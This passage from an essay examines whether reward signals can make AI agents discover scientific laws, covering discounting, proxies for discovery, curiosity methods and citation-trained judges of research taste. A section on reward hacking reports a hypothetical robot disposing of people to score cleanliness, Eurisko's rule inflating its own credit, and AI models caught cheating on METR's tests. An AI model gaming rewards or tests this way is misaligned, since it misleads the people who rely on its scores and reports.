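Giving the agent a memory solves this problem. If its situation in the evening includes a note of which instrument it used in the morning, the designer can reward it for using the same one again. Rewarding discovery would require memory anyway, since an agent shouldn't be rewarded twice for finding Kepler's third law.

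Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. If the reward can depend on the agent's whole history, the goal has to meet four conditions from the standard theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the goal ranks any two prospects, or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: the rankings never go round in a circle.
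- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two prospects never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

A Markov reward also requires a fifth condition, which concerns delay.

Continuity rules out a principle that many scientists would accept, that one should never risk fabricating data, however great the discovery. If an agent ranks an honest discovery above an honest failure, and an honest failure above a fabricated result, continuity requires that some gamble between discovery and fabrication be exactly as good as honest failure. The principle allows no such gamble, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of fabrication is too high. A designer could approximate the principle with an enormous penalty for fabrication,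 but a large enough reward for discovery would still outweigh a small enough risk. To follow the principle strictly, the designer would have to enforce it outside the reward function, for example by limiting what the agent can do.

As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a single number also forces the designer to make every part of a goal comparable with every other part. Scientists want several things from a theory, and *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) lists six that go back to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn: freedom from contradiction, agreement with other theories, accuracy, breadth, simplicity, and fruitfulness (roughly, how much further science a theory leads to). Scientists don't agree on how much each should count.

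For example, suppose theory X scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for simplicity, while theory Y scores 0.7 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on accuracy and 1 − *w* the weight on simplicity, the totals are

X: 0.4 + 0.5*w*

Y: 0.8 − 0.1*w*

X ranks above Y only if *w* is greater than 2/3. A designer who sets *w* at 0.6 has therefore already chosen Y, perhaps without knowing about either theory.

Silver and colleagues think that one number can represent weighted combinations like this well enough, and they regard methods that keep objectives separate as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to their paper, argues against this view. In practice, people also have to combine their values into one ranking when they decide which of two projects to fund. These results don't rule out an agent that discovers laws in order to get reward, but its designer would have to settle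 some questions in advance that scientists leave open.

### Goals written as programs

Rewards can be much more complex than a point for each pebble. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent single-player games to play in it. A game might involve bouncing a ball off the wall into a bin, or stacking blocks until the tower falls. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into short programs that score a record of what the player did. The programs can contain terms such as "then" and "until", so they can reward a sequence of actions, including using one instrument twice.

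Davidson and colleagues then built a system that writes new games by changing and recombining pieces of existing ones. It keeps those that score well on a learned measure of how human-like a game is. When a new game was of a type that people had also invented, human evaluators rated it about the same as the games people had made, but they found games of other types less fun and less human-like.

A machine can therefore produce both a goal and the reward for it. But evaluators rated games that scored higher on the learned measure as less creative, though more fun and easier to understand. A similar measure for research goals might favour questions like those scientists already ask.

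Davidson and colleagues also admit that it isn't obvious how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program. The goal "understand gravity" raises the same difficulty. A programmer could reward correct predictions of orbits, but this replaces the goal with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly.

### A law that takes 10,000 steps

Even with a perfect test for new laws, the reward might come too late to be useful. In reinforcement learning, designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, *γ*, for each step of delay:

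value now = *γ*ⁿ × reward after *n* steps.

Suppose the discount factor *γ* is 0.999. A law worth 1 that takes 10,000 steps to find is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045, at the start. A routine result worth only 0.05 that takes 100 steps is worth about 0.045. The agent therefore values the routine result about a thousand times as much as the law.

One reply is that a designer can make the agent more patient by discounting future rewards less. With *γ* above about 0.9997, the agent prefers the law to the routine result. Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition supports this reply because it ties the discount to the goal. If the goal doesn't depend on which of two outcomes is delayed, *γ* should be 1.

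But an agent that gives up on the law can produce another routine result every 100 steps, or a hundred of them over 10,000 steps.

| Discount factor | The law | One routine result | A hundred routine results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.000045 | 0.045 | 0.48 |
| 0.9999 | 0.37 | 0.050 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 |

Even without a discount, the routine work is worth five times as much as the law. The designer would also have to make the law worth more than 5, which requires knowing roughly how much routine work a law is worth.

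Changing these numbers doesn't help the agent learn how to find a law. Suppose an untrained agent has one chance in a million of finding the law in an attempt of 10,000 steps. It will take ten billion steps on average to receive its first reward, whatever the discount, and that reward won't show which of the last 10,000 steps mattered.

AlphaZero's reward also came only at the end, but a game of Go lasts a few hundred moves and always has a winner. When the players are equally matched, the result carries 1 bit of information. If an attempt succeeds only once in a million times, its result carries about 0.00002 bits on average, because it is nearly always a failure.

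Silver and colleagues accept that in a long stream of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". One of their solutions is for the agent to learn to predict its future reward and treat a rise in the prediction as a sign of progress. Similarly, a chess player can treat winning a queen as progress long before the game ends, because the player knows from many finished games that an extra queen usually wins. But an agent that has never found a scientific law has no such experience to learn from.

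The agent therefore needs other rewards along the way. Abel and colleagues distinguish rewards that define a task from "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Artificial curiosity can supply the second kind, as a reward for surprise did in Burda and colleagues' nine-room maze. An agent rewarded for discovering laws might likewise need curiosity to find its first one.

### Slow experiments

AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs, but a laboratory couldn't run that many experiments. Genesis, a robot scientist under construction at Chalmers University in Sweden, is designed around 1,000 small computer-controlled vessels for growing yeast. If each vessel completed one experiment a day, a hundred million experiments would take about 274 years.

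Gower and colleagues, who are building Genesis, argue from costs like these that reinforcement learning is the wrong model for scientific discovery. They also find it hard to define the reward. If the agent is the robot, it might be rewarded for following the protocol without spilling anything. If the agent is the software that improves the scientific theory, the reward would have to combine all six of Kuhn's virtues, and they call combining them a daunting task. They add that a robot scientist acts only to gain knowledge, unlike a chess program, which exists to make good moves.

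They prefer active learning, in which a program tries to build an accurate model and chooses each observation, usually where the model is least certain. Suppose a strain of yeast needs some minimum amount of sugar to grow, between 0 and 1,000 units. An active learner tests 500 units first and then keeps testing the middle of whatever range remains. Ten experiments locate the minimum to within one unit, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The programmer supplied the rule for choosing tests, whereas a reinforcement learner that started without such a rule would have to repeat the whole search many times to learn one.

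This argument is convincing for a laboratory with a well-defined problem. It applies less to an agent that can practise many times in a simulator before it experiments on the yeast. Gower and colleagues also accept that reinforcement learning could help choose experiments or run the equipment. Active learning has weaknesses too. For example, a learner that always measures where it is least certain can get stuck on a noisy instrument, just as an agent rewarded for surprise keeps tossing a fair coin.

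Active learning also does not choose the subject. Genesis is meant to produce a more detailed and accurate model of baker's yeast than any that exists. People chose that aim, along with the genes, chemicals and reactions that the model can include.

### Proxies for a discovery

Any outcome reward for science needs a test that a computer or a person can apply to each result. There are four main candidates.

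| Proxy | What it captures | What it misses | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof follows from its axioms | Whether the theorem matters, and whether its formal statement means what people intended | Often seconds |
| Experimental measurement | Whether something works under the conditions of the test | Why it works, and whether it would work elsewhere | Often hours or days |
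| Held-out prediction | Accuracy on data that the agent has not seen | Whether a short general law produced the predictions | Short, once the data exist |
| Reviewers' scores | Novelty, clarity and importance, in the reviewers' opinion | Errors they overlook and ideas they undervalue | Often weeks |

Kepler's third law would score differently under each of these rewards. A proof checker could confirm that the law follows from Newton's theory for a light planet on a circular orbit, but not that real planets obey the law or the theory. One measurement of Jupiter's period would confirm one case. Held-out prediction is a better test. Uranus is 19.19 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the law predicts a period of 19.19^1.5, or about 84.1 years, and the true period is 84.0 years. But the orbit-predicting network that Vafa and colleagues trained would also pass this kind of test, though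 it never produced a law.

Reviewers could recognise a law's importance, which the other three tests can't detect. But reviewers might also have missed Kepler's third law, since he published it in 1619 in a book about the harmonies of the heavens.

Reviewers also give passing scores to ordinary papers. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* describes a paper written by the "AI scientist" of Sakana AI, a Tokyo research group. The paper passed the first round of review for a leading AI conference, as did more than two thirds of the human-written papers. The result suggests that the system can write a competent paper, which is far less than finding a new law.

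Silver and Sutton would count most reviewing as prejudgement, because reviewers score a paper before anyone knows what it will lead to. Later use of a result would be a better grounded reward, but it brings back the problem of delay.

Designers could combine the tests by rewarding an agent only for a short formula that predicts new observations under new conditions, which would exclude both a huge network and a lucky guess. They could also add a reward trained on scientists' judgements of which questions are worth asking. Each addition covers something the others miss, but the designer must also decide how much weight to give it.

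### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has the fastest and most reliable of these tests, and in 2026 it provided the most striking evidence for outcome rewards. The Economist reports that OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem that autumn, then published solutions to more than 300 open questions in one day.

The prize problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced its result in September 2026, so it remains a claim. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only if a solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

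The other solutions also need checking by mathematicians or a proof checker. Even after a proof checker accepts a proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question.

It is also uncertain how much outcome rewards contributed to these results. The Economist explains that leading laboratories rely on "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which rewards a model for solving tasks that have objectively correct answers. It reports speculation that the mathematics papers were a by-product of one such training run. If the speculation is correct and most of the proofs hold, a reward for correct answers can take a machine well beyond its human examples, as Silver and Sutton predicted.

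Some evidence suggests that such training also improves other abilities. The Economist describes preliminary research, led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which a version of Alibaba's Qwen model trained on questions about protein folding also improved at spatial, scientific and general reasoning. *Reward is enough* would lead one to expect this kind of spillover. But the article also suggests that training on scientific problems may make models more uneven, with superhuman ability in some subjects and laughable errors in others.

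A correct proof can also leave people without the understanding they wanted. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many still wanted to know why it was true. An agent rewarded for proofs that pass a proof checker would get the same reward for this proof as for one that explained why.

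Mathematicians had already posed the 300 open questions. AI companies are also drawn to checkable problems because hard problems with definite answers make good training material. According to The Economist, this is probably the real reason they invest so heavily in science. A system rewarded for checkable answers has an incentive to work on questions that have them, and these may not be the questions that lead to new scientific laws.

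### Reward hacking

Outside mathematics, an agent can more easily pass the tests without doing what they were meant to encourage. This is called reward hacking. Silver and colleagues imagined a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness and so learns to handle dishes and encourage children to be tidy. Glukhov replied that the robot could earn the same reward by getting rid of the dishes, the children and their parents. He argues that people would have to supply the missing rules themselves, and more of them as the robot became more capable.

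Discovery is especially exposed to this problem because real discoveries are rare. Suppose an agent makes a genuine discovery once in 100,000 attempts, and its test wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 of the other results. For every reward it earns for a discovery, the agent will receive about 100 for worthless results. Training makes whatever earned the rewards more common, so it would mostly teach the agent to produce worthless results that pass the test.

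For even half of the rewards to go to discoveries, the test can wrongly accept at most about one in 100,000 worthless results. A proof checker may well achieve this, but reviewers and single experiments do not. The error rate can also rise during training as the agent gets better at finding worthless results that the test accepts.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has caught models cheating in its tests, which are mostly software tasks. Cheating can change a score a great deal. For example, a model that appears to complete 60 out of 100 tasks but cheated on 20 of those scores 60% if cheating counts as success and 40% if it counts as failure.

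Testers can correct the score only if they notice the cheating. A reward based on the same tasks would have the same weakness, and a training run can include far more attempts than people could read.

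## Can a machine choose its own questions?

Every outcome reward needs a finished result to check. A question comes before any result, so rewarding an agent for choosing good questions requires a judgement that nobody can verify yet, sometimes for decades. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on pea plants in 1866, and other biologists took little notice until 1900, when botanists working separately reported similar results. A reward based on the influence of Mendel's question would have come 34 years after he published and 16 years after he died.

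New questions are also easy to produce. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) lists 123,128 scientific concepts and records which pairs appear together in the title or abstract of a paper. About 7.6 billion pairs are possible, but only 168 million, or about 2%, appear in the 58 million papers it used. Two concepts picked at random will therefore probably give a new question, but few of the remaining pairs would make a good project. An agent rewarded only for novelty could not tell which ones.

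### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat made the first well-known attempt to program a sense of what is interesting. His program AM, the subject of his 1976 Stanford thesis, started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 rules of thumb. It kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for how worthwhile it seemed, and did the highest-scoring one first. One rule was to look at extreme cases of any interesting function, and AM applied it to the function that counts a whole number's divisors. This led it to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes, a central concept of mathematics that no one had asked it to find. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, though it could not prove anything.

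In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's account of AM with the details of the program, and argued that some of its important steps depended on rules too specialised to count as general guidance. Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation that year in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, and a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. Much of AM's apparent taste therefore came from Lisp. AM found fewer good concepts as its concepts became harder to express briefly in the language.

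Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also write new rules of thumb, and it gave rules credit for the discoveries they led to. One new rule looked for concepts with high scores and added its own name to their lists of discoverers. This early case of reward hacking raised the rule's score almost to the maximum.

### Tasks just out of reach

AM's scores reflected Lenat's opinion of what is interesting in mathematics. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on the subject. His method starts with a problem solver, which can be an ordinary program or a neural network, and a list of the tasks it has learned. It searches for a new task together with a change to the solver, and accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

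- The old solver fails at the new task.
- The changed solver succeeds at it.
- The changed solver still succeeds at every earlier task.

Suppose the solver can multiply two numbers but can't yet cube one. PowerPlay might set it the task of cubing 7, and the changed solver might do this by using its multiplication routine twice. If the new routine works for any number, cubing 12 no longer counts as a new task. Doing an old task with less time or memory also qualifies as a new task, so a solver that had memorised the planets' orbital periods could make progress by replacing them with Kepler's third law.

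The order of the search determines which task comes first. In one version, a small program proposes the task, changes the solver and runs the checks, and its share of the search time halves with each extra bit of its length. The search therefore reaches it after about

running time × 2^(length in bits)

steps. A program of 10 bits that runs for 1,000 steps will finish after about a million steps of searching, while one of 30 bits with the same running time will take about a trillion. PowerPlay thus chooses whatever is easiest to invent, learn and verify. Schmidhuber mentions the complaint that scientists invent problems to suit their methods, and presents PowerPlay as a formal version of that habit.

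The easiest new task may be worthless. "Answer 1011 when shown 0010" is beyond any solver that hasn't learned it, and there are endless tasks like it. Schmidhuber accepts that a run of easy tasks could delay harder ones, but he expects easy new tasks to become rarer. The solver's memory is limited, so it will have to reuse code across tasks, and such code usually also solves tasks that nobody has tried, which then stop being new.

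This is a good argument against repetition, but it doesn't show that the remaining tasks will matter to anyone. The rule against forgetting could make things worse, since a solver that filled its memory with arbitrary answers would have little room for anything better. Schmidhuber's second version of the method allows some forgetting if overall performance improves. He also suggests regularly inserting tasks chosen by people, to push the system in a useful direction. That would probably help, but people would then be choosing some of the questions.

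Other agents set their own goals without PowerPlay's strict conditions. These "autotelic" agents commonly record how often they reach each goal and favour those where their success rate is changing fastest. For example, a laboratory robot's success rate might have stayed at 98% for pouring a liquid, risen from 40% to 60% for weighing a powder, and stayed at 0% for growing a crystal. The robot would practise weighing. This is a sensible way to learn laboratory skills, but like any reward for learning progress, it would lead the robot to neglect growing crystals, even if the laboratory was built for that purpose.

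### Experiments that the agent designs

A scientist's question is usually about the world rather than about the scientist's own skill. Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, designed an agent that asks yes-or-no questions and finds the answers by experiment. It works as follows:

1. A neural network called the controller writes the weights of a second, smaller network, which is the experiment.
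2. A third network, the world model, predicts how likely the answer is to be yes.
3. The experiment runs. It can take actions, decide when to stop, and return yes or no.
4. The world model learns from the answer, and the controller receives a reward that depends on how far the prediction has moved.

Suppose the world model gave "yes" a 10% chance, the answer was yes, and the retrained model would have given it 80%. The information gain is about 1.97 bits. A shift from 50% to 55% would have gained less than 0.01 bits. The controller therefore gets the most reward from questions that the world model gets confidently wrong. Each step of the experiment also slightly reduces the reward, so the controller first tries questions it can answer in a few steps.

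Herrmann and colleagues tested the parts of this design separately. In one study, an agent had to reach a goal while a simulated force field pushed it around. The simulation contained no randomness, so they rewarded prediction error instead of information gain. The invented experiments led the agent to explore effectively, which helped it find the goal. In the other study, the experiments were pure computations with no outside world, a kind of thought experiment. Some of these were interesting at first and then became boring as the world model learned to predict them.

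The controller could in principle ask any question that an experiment can settle, but most such questions are useless. Herrmann and colleagues give an example from a 1997 forerunner, in which two competing programs bet on the results of computations. One possible bet was whether memory cell 15 would contain the number 5 when a program stopped. This question has a definite answer that may surprise the losing program, but the answer has no further use.

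The reply is that such an agent usually has an outside reward as well. The reward for curiosity disappears once the agent knows the answer, whereas food keeps its value, so the outside reward dominates in the long run. If the agent can learn everything about its surroundings, the reward for curiosity even becomes negligible by comparison. But a scientist can't learn everything, because there will always be another memory cell to ask about. The reply also relies on the outside reward to determine what is important, and nobody knows how to write that reward for science.

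### Questions whose answers change beliefs

Language models have a lot of background knowledge that helps in choosing questions, including which memory cells are of no interest to people. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues built a system that uses this knowledge to explore a dataset without a person supplying a research question. The system proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, writes and runs the code, and measures how much the result changes the language model's beliefs.

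The system measures belief by asking the same question repeatedly. Before the test, it asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yes answers. After the test, it shows the model the result and asks 30 more times. The estimated belief starts at

(1 + yes answers before) / 32

and ends at

(1 + yes answers before + yes answers after) / 62.

If 24 of the model's first answers are yes, its belief is 25/32, or 0.78. If only three answers are yes after it is given the result, its belief falls to 28/62, or 0.45. The system counts this as a surprise because the belief has crossed 0.5. Nine yes answers would have lowered the belief only to 0.55, and the result would not have counted.

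Each hypothesis can lead to others, so the search forms a tree. One branch in Agarwal and colleagues' example uses data on hurricanes. It starts with whether property damage differed between decades, moves on to whether damage rises with wind speed, and then to whether hurricanes with more feminine names cause more damage. To choose where to continue, the system gives each branch the score

surprises / visits + *C* × √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits),

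where *C* is a number that sets how much it explores. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the system has hardly tried.

Suppose *C* is 1 and two branches share a parent with 12 visits. Branch A has had four surprises in ten visits and scores 1.10. Branch B has had none in two visits and scores 1.58, so the system tries B. After three more visits to B without a surprise, B scores 1.04 and A scores 1.14, so the system returns to A. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, can reach a surprising hypothesis that lies beyond an unsurprising one on the same branch.

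Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, testing up to 500 hypotheses on each. They compared it with four simpler methods that used the same language model, GPT-4o, and the same measure of surprise. One generated every hypothesis independently, another followed a single line of enquiry, a greedy search always continued from the best branch so far, and a beam search kept the best eight candidates at each level. The system's tree search found between 5% and 29% more surprises than these methods, and did best on 17 of the datasets. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, the total rose slightly but tree search did no better than greedy search. The advantage of tree search may therefore shrink with stronger models.

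They also tested whether the reward leads to questions that people care about. They ran the search with four different rewards and asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject to rate the results. In the last two columns, 0 means no and 1 means yes.

| Reward used in the search | Results that surprised people | Interesting to people | Useful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
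| Change in the model's beliefs | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says the hypothesis is surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in the model's beliefs was by far the best way to surprise people, much better than asking the model what is surprising. But it did not produce questions that people found more interesting or useful.

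Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. The ratings offer some support for this, since they hardly varied with the reward used. The raters were recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis, which is little time to judge its scientific value. But if people can't rate importance reliably under these conditions, the study can't show that surprise leads to importance.

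To support the use of surprise, Agarwal and colleagues rely on a 2023 study by Feng Shi and James Evans, which found that surprising combinations of ideas in published papers often go with high impact. This is evidence in favour of surprise, but researchers had thought each combination worth months of work, and most of the papers had presumably satisfied reviewers too. A machine that generates 500 hypotheses has not yet applied either filter, so its surprising hypotheses may not be linked to high impact in the same way.

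Rewarding surprise can also reward mistakes. Suppose the language model rates 200 hypotheses as unlikely, all of them are false, and the system tests each one at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. About ten will appear true by chance, and each could count as a surprise. Small samples cause the opposite error, often failing to show real effects. The claim about hurricane names is a warning, because psychologists published a version of it in 2014, about deaths rather than damage, and other researchers soon disputed the statistics. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 of their system's experiments and judged about 98% of them valid and correctly programmed, but even such experiments can produce false results by chance.

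A language model can also be surprised by something that specialists have known for years. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting the model consult published papers before it states its belief. That would bring its surprise closer to a scientist's. People would still have to supply the data, and so would still choose what to measure.

### What scientists find interesting

Engineers could instead ask scientists which questions are interesting and train a machine to predict their answers. Gu and Krenn collected such answers with SciMuse, a system that finds the main concepts in two researchers' recent papers and prompts GPT-4 to propose a project they could do together. In the main study, 110 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society, nearly all of them natural scientists, rated 4,451 proposals from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting").

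The proposals' average rating was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, although a quarter received a 4 or 5. For some proposals, Gu and Krenn gave GPT-4 a pair of concepts that a separate program predicted would attract many citations if a paper combined them. These proposals averaged 2.35, compared with 2.45 for random pairs of concepts and 2.41 when GPT-4 was given only the titles of the researchers' papers. The difference between 2.35 and 2.45 is small enough to be chance. Still, concepts that already had many citations raised a proposal's predicted impact and lowered its ratings, so predicted impact and ratings seem to measure different things.

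Low ratings don't necessarily mean that machines are bad at proposing projects. In a smaller comparison, doctoral students had ten minutes to write each proposal from the same material. Six group leaders gave the students' proposals an average rating of 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and the newer GPT-5.2's 2.58, which are too close to show that any was better. But ten minutes is not long to think of a project, and the language models could draw on far more reading.

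Machines could predict the ratings a little better than chance. Given one proposal that a group leader had rated 4 or 5 and another with a lower rating, GPT-4o ranked them correctly about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small neural network given only data about the concepts, not the text, reached 63%. Of the five proposals that this network ranked highest, about half had received a 4 or 5, twice the overall rate. In an earlier account of the study, *Generation and Human-Expert Evaluation of Interesting Research Ideas Using Knowledge Graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) wrote that machine learning could predict interest "with high precision". The latest version describes the signal as weak but not negligible, which fits these numbers better.

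An agent trained on such ratings might learn to suggest the kinds of ideas each scientist already likes. The group leaders gave lower ratings to proposals that involved researchers in distant fields. Gu and Krenn can't tell whether the leaders disliked the distance or preferred ideas close to their own work, because the two always went together. They respond that they never meant interest to equal importance. They treat it as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought, and note that an important idea can be obvious and an interesting one impractical. On this view, a predictor of interest could shorten the list of questions for a scientist to consider, but an agent working alone would need something more to decide which of them to spend years on.

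### Taste learned from citations

Ratings from group leaders are slow and expensive to collect, whereas scientists produce citations all the time. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a language model as a judge. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and received a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

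Tong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same paper in both orders. Their best judge, built on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% scored by OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after those in its training data. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, so some of what it learned applies across fields.

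They then used a smaller judge to train a second model to propose research. The model reads a paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so if there are four ideas, one that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 2/3. After training, three other language models preferred the larger model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

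Much of this gain didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge that had never trained on citations, the resulting model still won 73% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so these results show that one set of language models can learn to produce ideas that another set rates highly. The judge reads only a title and an abstract, so training can reward an attractive abstract whether or not the idea is good.

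The more basic worry is that a mediocre paper on a popular subject can collect more citations than an excellent paper on a neglected one. Tong and colleagues reduced this problem by matching papers by field and date. In further tests they matched pairs by author or by topic, and the trained judges still did 8 to 12 percentage points better than the untrained models, so the judges aren't just recognising famous authors or busy fields.

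The best judge may still be recognising what is about to become popular. It also predicted with 86% accuracy which papers would get more attention online, and with 88% accuracy which would get better scores from conference reviewers. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence of a general scientific taste, but a judge that had learned only to predict popularity would probably do well on the same tests.

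Tong and colleagues also reply, more fundamentally, that taste in science has always been a community's verdict. They cite Hume, who argued that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste. They also define a paper's impact as all the citations it can ever be expected to receive, so a neglected paper that becomes famous late would count as good. But their training data can't include those later years. Suppose paper A gets 50 citations a year for three years and then none, while paper B gets 2 a year for 20 years and then 100 a year. After five years A leads by 150 to 10, and the judge would learn to rate A higher. B overtakes A in its 22nd year. Tong and colleagues admit this weakness and suggest modelling how citations grow over time, but B's early record looks much like that of a paper that will never be useful.

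Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, use citations in a narrower way. Their reward model takes a research goal and an idea for pursuing it, and predicts how much impact the idea will have. Training with this reward led their idea generator to produce ideas with higher estimated impact. To avoid relying on the reward model to evaluate the results, they compared the new ideas with ones that scientists had actually pursued for the same goal, taking into account how well cited those had been. They describe citations as a noisy but plentiful proxy. Because the goal is part of the input, the system learns how to approach a question but not which question to ask.

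Tong and colleagues' papers from 2025 also had little time to gather citations. A better test of importance would be to show a judge papers from 1996 and compare its choices with what scientists think of those papers now. Today's language models can't be tested fairly this way, because their training text includes the thirty years that followed. A researcher would first have to train a model only on writing from before 1996, and could then ask it for questions that nobody at the time had thought to ask.

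## Do today's research agents pursue discovery on their own?

A machine that can come up with good questions may still never work on one until somebody tells it to. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to tell whether an agent built on a language model is curious. The paper derived five "commitments" that a curious agent has to meet, basing them on the research on artificial curiosity that Schmidhuber, a co-author, began in 1990.

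### Five commitments

Four of the commitments each come with a test that engineers could run without looking inside the agent. The fourth test clears the agent's context, which is the text that a language model can use at one time.

| Commitment | What the agent does | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and compare it with what happens |
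| Update | Improves its predictions from what it is observing now | Its errors on new cases fall by more than those of a copy that did not see the observations |
| Act to learn | Chooses actions because it expects to learn from them | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and loses this preference when engineers switch off its intrinsic reward |
| Retain | Keeps what it learned after the observations have left its context | Its predictions stay accurate when engineers clear its context, but not when they also erase its memory |
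| Choose | Decides for itself what to investigate | None |

Suppose an agent is trying to find the temperatures at which various new plastics become brittle. At first its predictions for plastics it hasn't tested are wrong by 40 degrees on average. After ten experiments they are wrong by 8 degrees, while a copy that never saw the results is still wrong by 40, so the agent passes the second test. The comparison with the copy is needed because a language model may have read about similar plastics, and could then predict well without having learned anything in the laboratory. If engineers then clear the agent's context but leave its notes, its error should stay near 8 degrees, and it should go back to 40 if they erase the notes too.

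For the third test, the agent could choose between two measurements that require the same resources. Its rival hypotheses predict the same result for the first measurement and different results for the second. A curious agent would choose the second.

Amayuelas and colleagues count an agent as curious about a given task if it meets the first four commitments, and as curious in an open-ended way if it meets all five. The fourth seems too strict as a condition for curiosity, since a person who can no longer form lasting memories can still be curious about a crossword clue. But it is a sensible condition for an artificial scientist, which could hardly work on a subject for years without remembering any of it.

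The fifth commitment is the closest to unprompted research, and it is the only one without a test. Szeider's experiment could be a starting point for one. In it, language models with no assigned task set themselves projects, although his prompt told them to choose something to explore.

### Sampling and investigating

Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that today's language-model agents "explore stochastically", meaning they vary their output without investigating. The researchers base this conclusion on the published designs of existing systems and present their tests as a first step.

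A language model calculates how likely each next word is, given the text in its context. Engineers can get more varied ideas from it by making it choose unlikely words more often, generating many answers and keeping the best, or searching through a tree of possible answers. These methods all sample from the same model, and none of them improves its predictions about plastics. An agent that works this way might write a hundred hypotheses and test them in any order, whereas a curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

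Some methods, which their designers call curious, reward a model for producing text to which it assigns low probability. A model could earn this reward for an unusual sentence about plastic without anyone testing a sample. Other agents keep a memory of past failures or a growing library of programs that worked. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that these agents retain something useful, but the designs don't score the agent's predictions, so the agent cannot choose actions based on whether it expects them to improve its predictions.

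They make exceptions for a few systems, including WorldLLM and AutoDiscovery, because what these systems expect to learn affects what they do next. Another exception is SENSEI, which trains a world model as it explores and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain. None of the three fully meets the fifth commitment. People specified the world that WorldLLM explores and supplied AutoDiscovery's datasets, and SENSEI's criterion for what is interesting is fixed before it starts.

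This verdict is convincing for systems whose designs plainly lack a predictor, but less so for language-model agents in general, because a large neural network might predict its surroundings without a separate part for it. Amayuelas and colleagues say that in such cases one should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. By that standard, their claim that current agents do not explore curiously goes beyond their evidence, and settling it would require running the tests.

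### Learning in context and in training

One objection to the verdict is that language models do learn while they work, through the in-context learning that Elmoznino and colleagues used to calculate curiosity rewards. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that in-context learning can satisfy the first two commitments. They argue that it fails the third because the agent still acts to complete its task rather than to learn, and the fourth because the improvement disappears once the observations no longer fit in the context.

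They add that no change of prompt could fix either failure, which seems too strong. Engineers could tell an agent to run whichever experiment would best distinguish between its hypotheses, and to save the results in a file that it rereads later. Such an agent might well pass the third and fourth tests, with the instruction serving as the intrinsic reward that engineers can switch off. Amayuelas and colleagues say that an agent with a memory could meet the commitments, although they expect memory to be a bottleneck because it can influence the model only through a limited context. The agent in this example would still not be doing unprompted research, because somebody told it to investigate.

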